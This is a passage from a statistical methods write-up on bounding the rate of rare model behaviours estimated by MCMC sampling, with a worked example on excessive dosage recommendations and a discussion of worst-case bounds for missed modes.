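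| Diagnostics | The largest R-hat for log probability, length and relevance is 1.004 within each mode and 1.6 across all chains. The ESS for the behaviour is 100,000 in English and 33,000 in French. |
| Checks beyond the samples | We planted six artificial modes, each a family of questions with the same opening phrase. The chains entered four of them. |
| Conditional estimate | 0.1% in English (MCSE 0.01 percentage points) and 0.3% in French (MCSE 0.03). We do not know the relative weights of the two modes. With random error, the rate over both is between 0.08% and 0.36%. |
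| Interval with missed mass | 0.08% to 1.4% if ε is at most 1%, and 0.08% to 5.3% if ε is at most 5% |
| Overturning mass | 0.64% for the conclusion that the rate is below 1% |
| Value of ε | We cannot defend one. |

Whatever the true weights of the two modes are, the combined rate must lie between the rates in each, so the interval runs from the lower limit for English to the upper limit for French. The researchers do not pool the draws from the two modes, because the pooled rate, 0.15%, would depend on the starting rule.

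The chains missed two of the six planted modes, which makes it hard to argue that ε is zero.

A one-sentence summary of the study could read: "On the English and French questions that our chains reached, the model recommended an excessive dose in 0.08% to 0.36% of cases, but the overall rate could be 1% or more if unvisited questions make up at least 0.64% of the target distribution."

### Are such intervals too wide to use?

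Statisticians have long raised this objection. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. The textbook describes the equivalent bounds on a treatment effect as uninteresting in many applications. We observe each person's outcome either with the treatment or without it, so half of the outcomes are missing. For a yes-or-no outcome, the interval between the bounds has a width of 1 and always includes zero.

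When ε is small, the interval is much narrower and can answer some questions. If a behaviour occurs in 30% of draws and ε is at most 5%, the true rate is between 28.5% and 33.5%. A small ε can also be enough to rank two models. Suppose one model shows the behaviour in 0.1% of draws and another in 10%, with ε at most 5% for each. The first model's true rate is at most 5.1% and the second's is at least 9.5%, so the second's is higher.

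*Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) makes a similar point about poverty comparisons. It describes worst-case bounds as a summary of the information in the data alone, and notes that wide bounds may still allow an analyst to compare two populations.

For claims that a behaviour is very rare, the objection is largely correct. If the tolerance is one in a million, any plausible allowance for missed modes gives an interval that extends far above it. Narrowing the interval would require an assumption about what happens in the missed modes. Assuming that the visited rate applies there too comes close to what Manski calls "wishful extrapolation", the use of untenable assumptions to extend a finding. Manski blames such practices partly on incentives, since scientists gain more from strong findings than from cautious ones. We would report that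 the draws do not support the claim and look for other evidence, such as a proof about the target distribution or an analysis of how the network produces the behaviour.

Another practical worry is that readers will ignore a warning if every report carries the same one. A general statement that the chains may have missed something deserves to be ignored, because it applies equally to every MCMC estimate. The overturning mass, however, varies with the conclusion. In the dosage study, it is 0.64% for the claim that the rate is below 1% but about 94% for the claim that the rate is below 94%, so a reader can weigh the two claims very differently.
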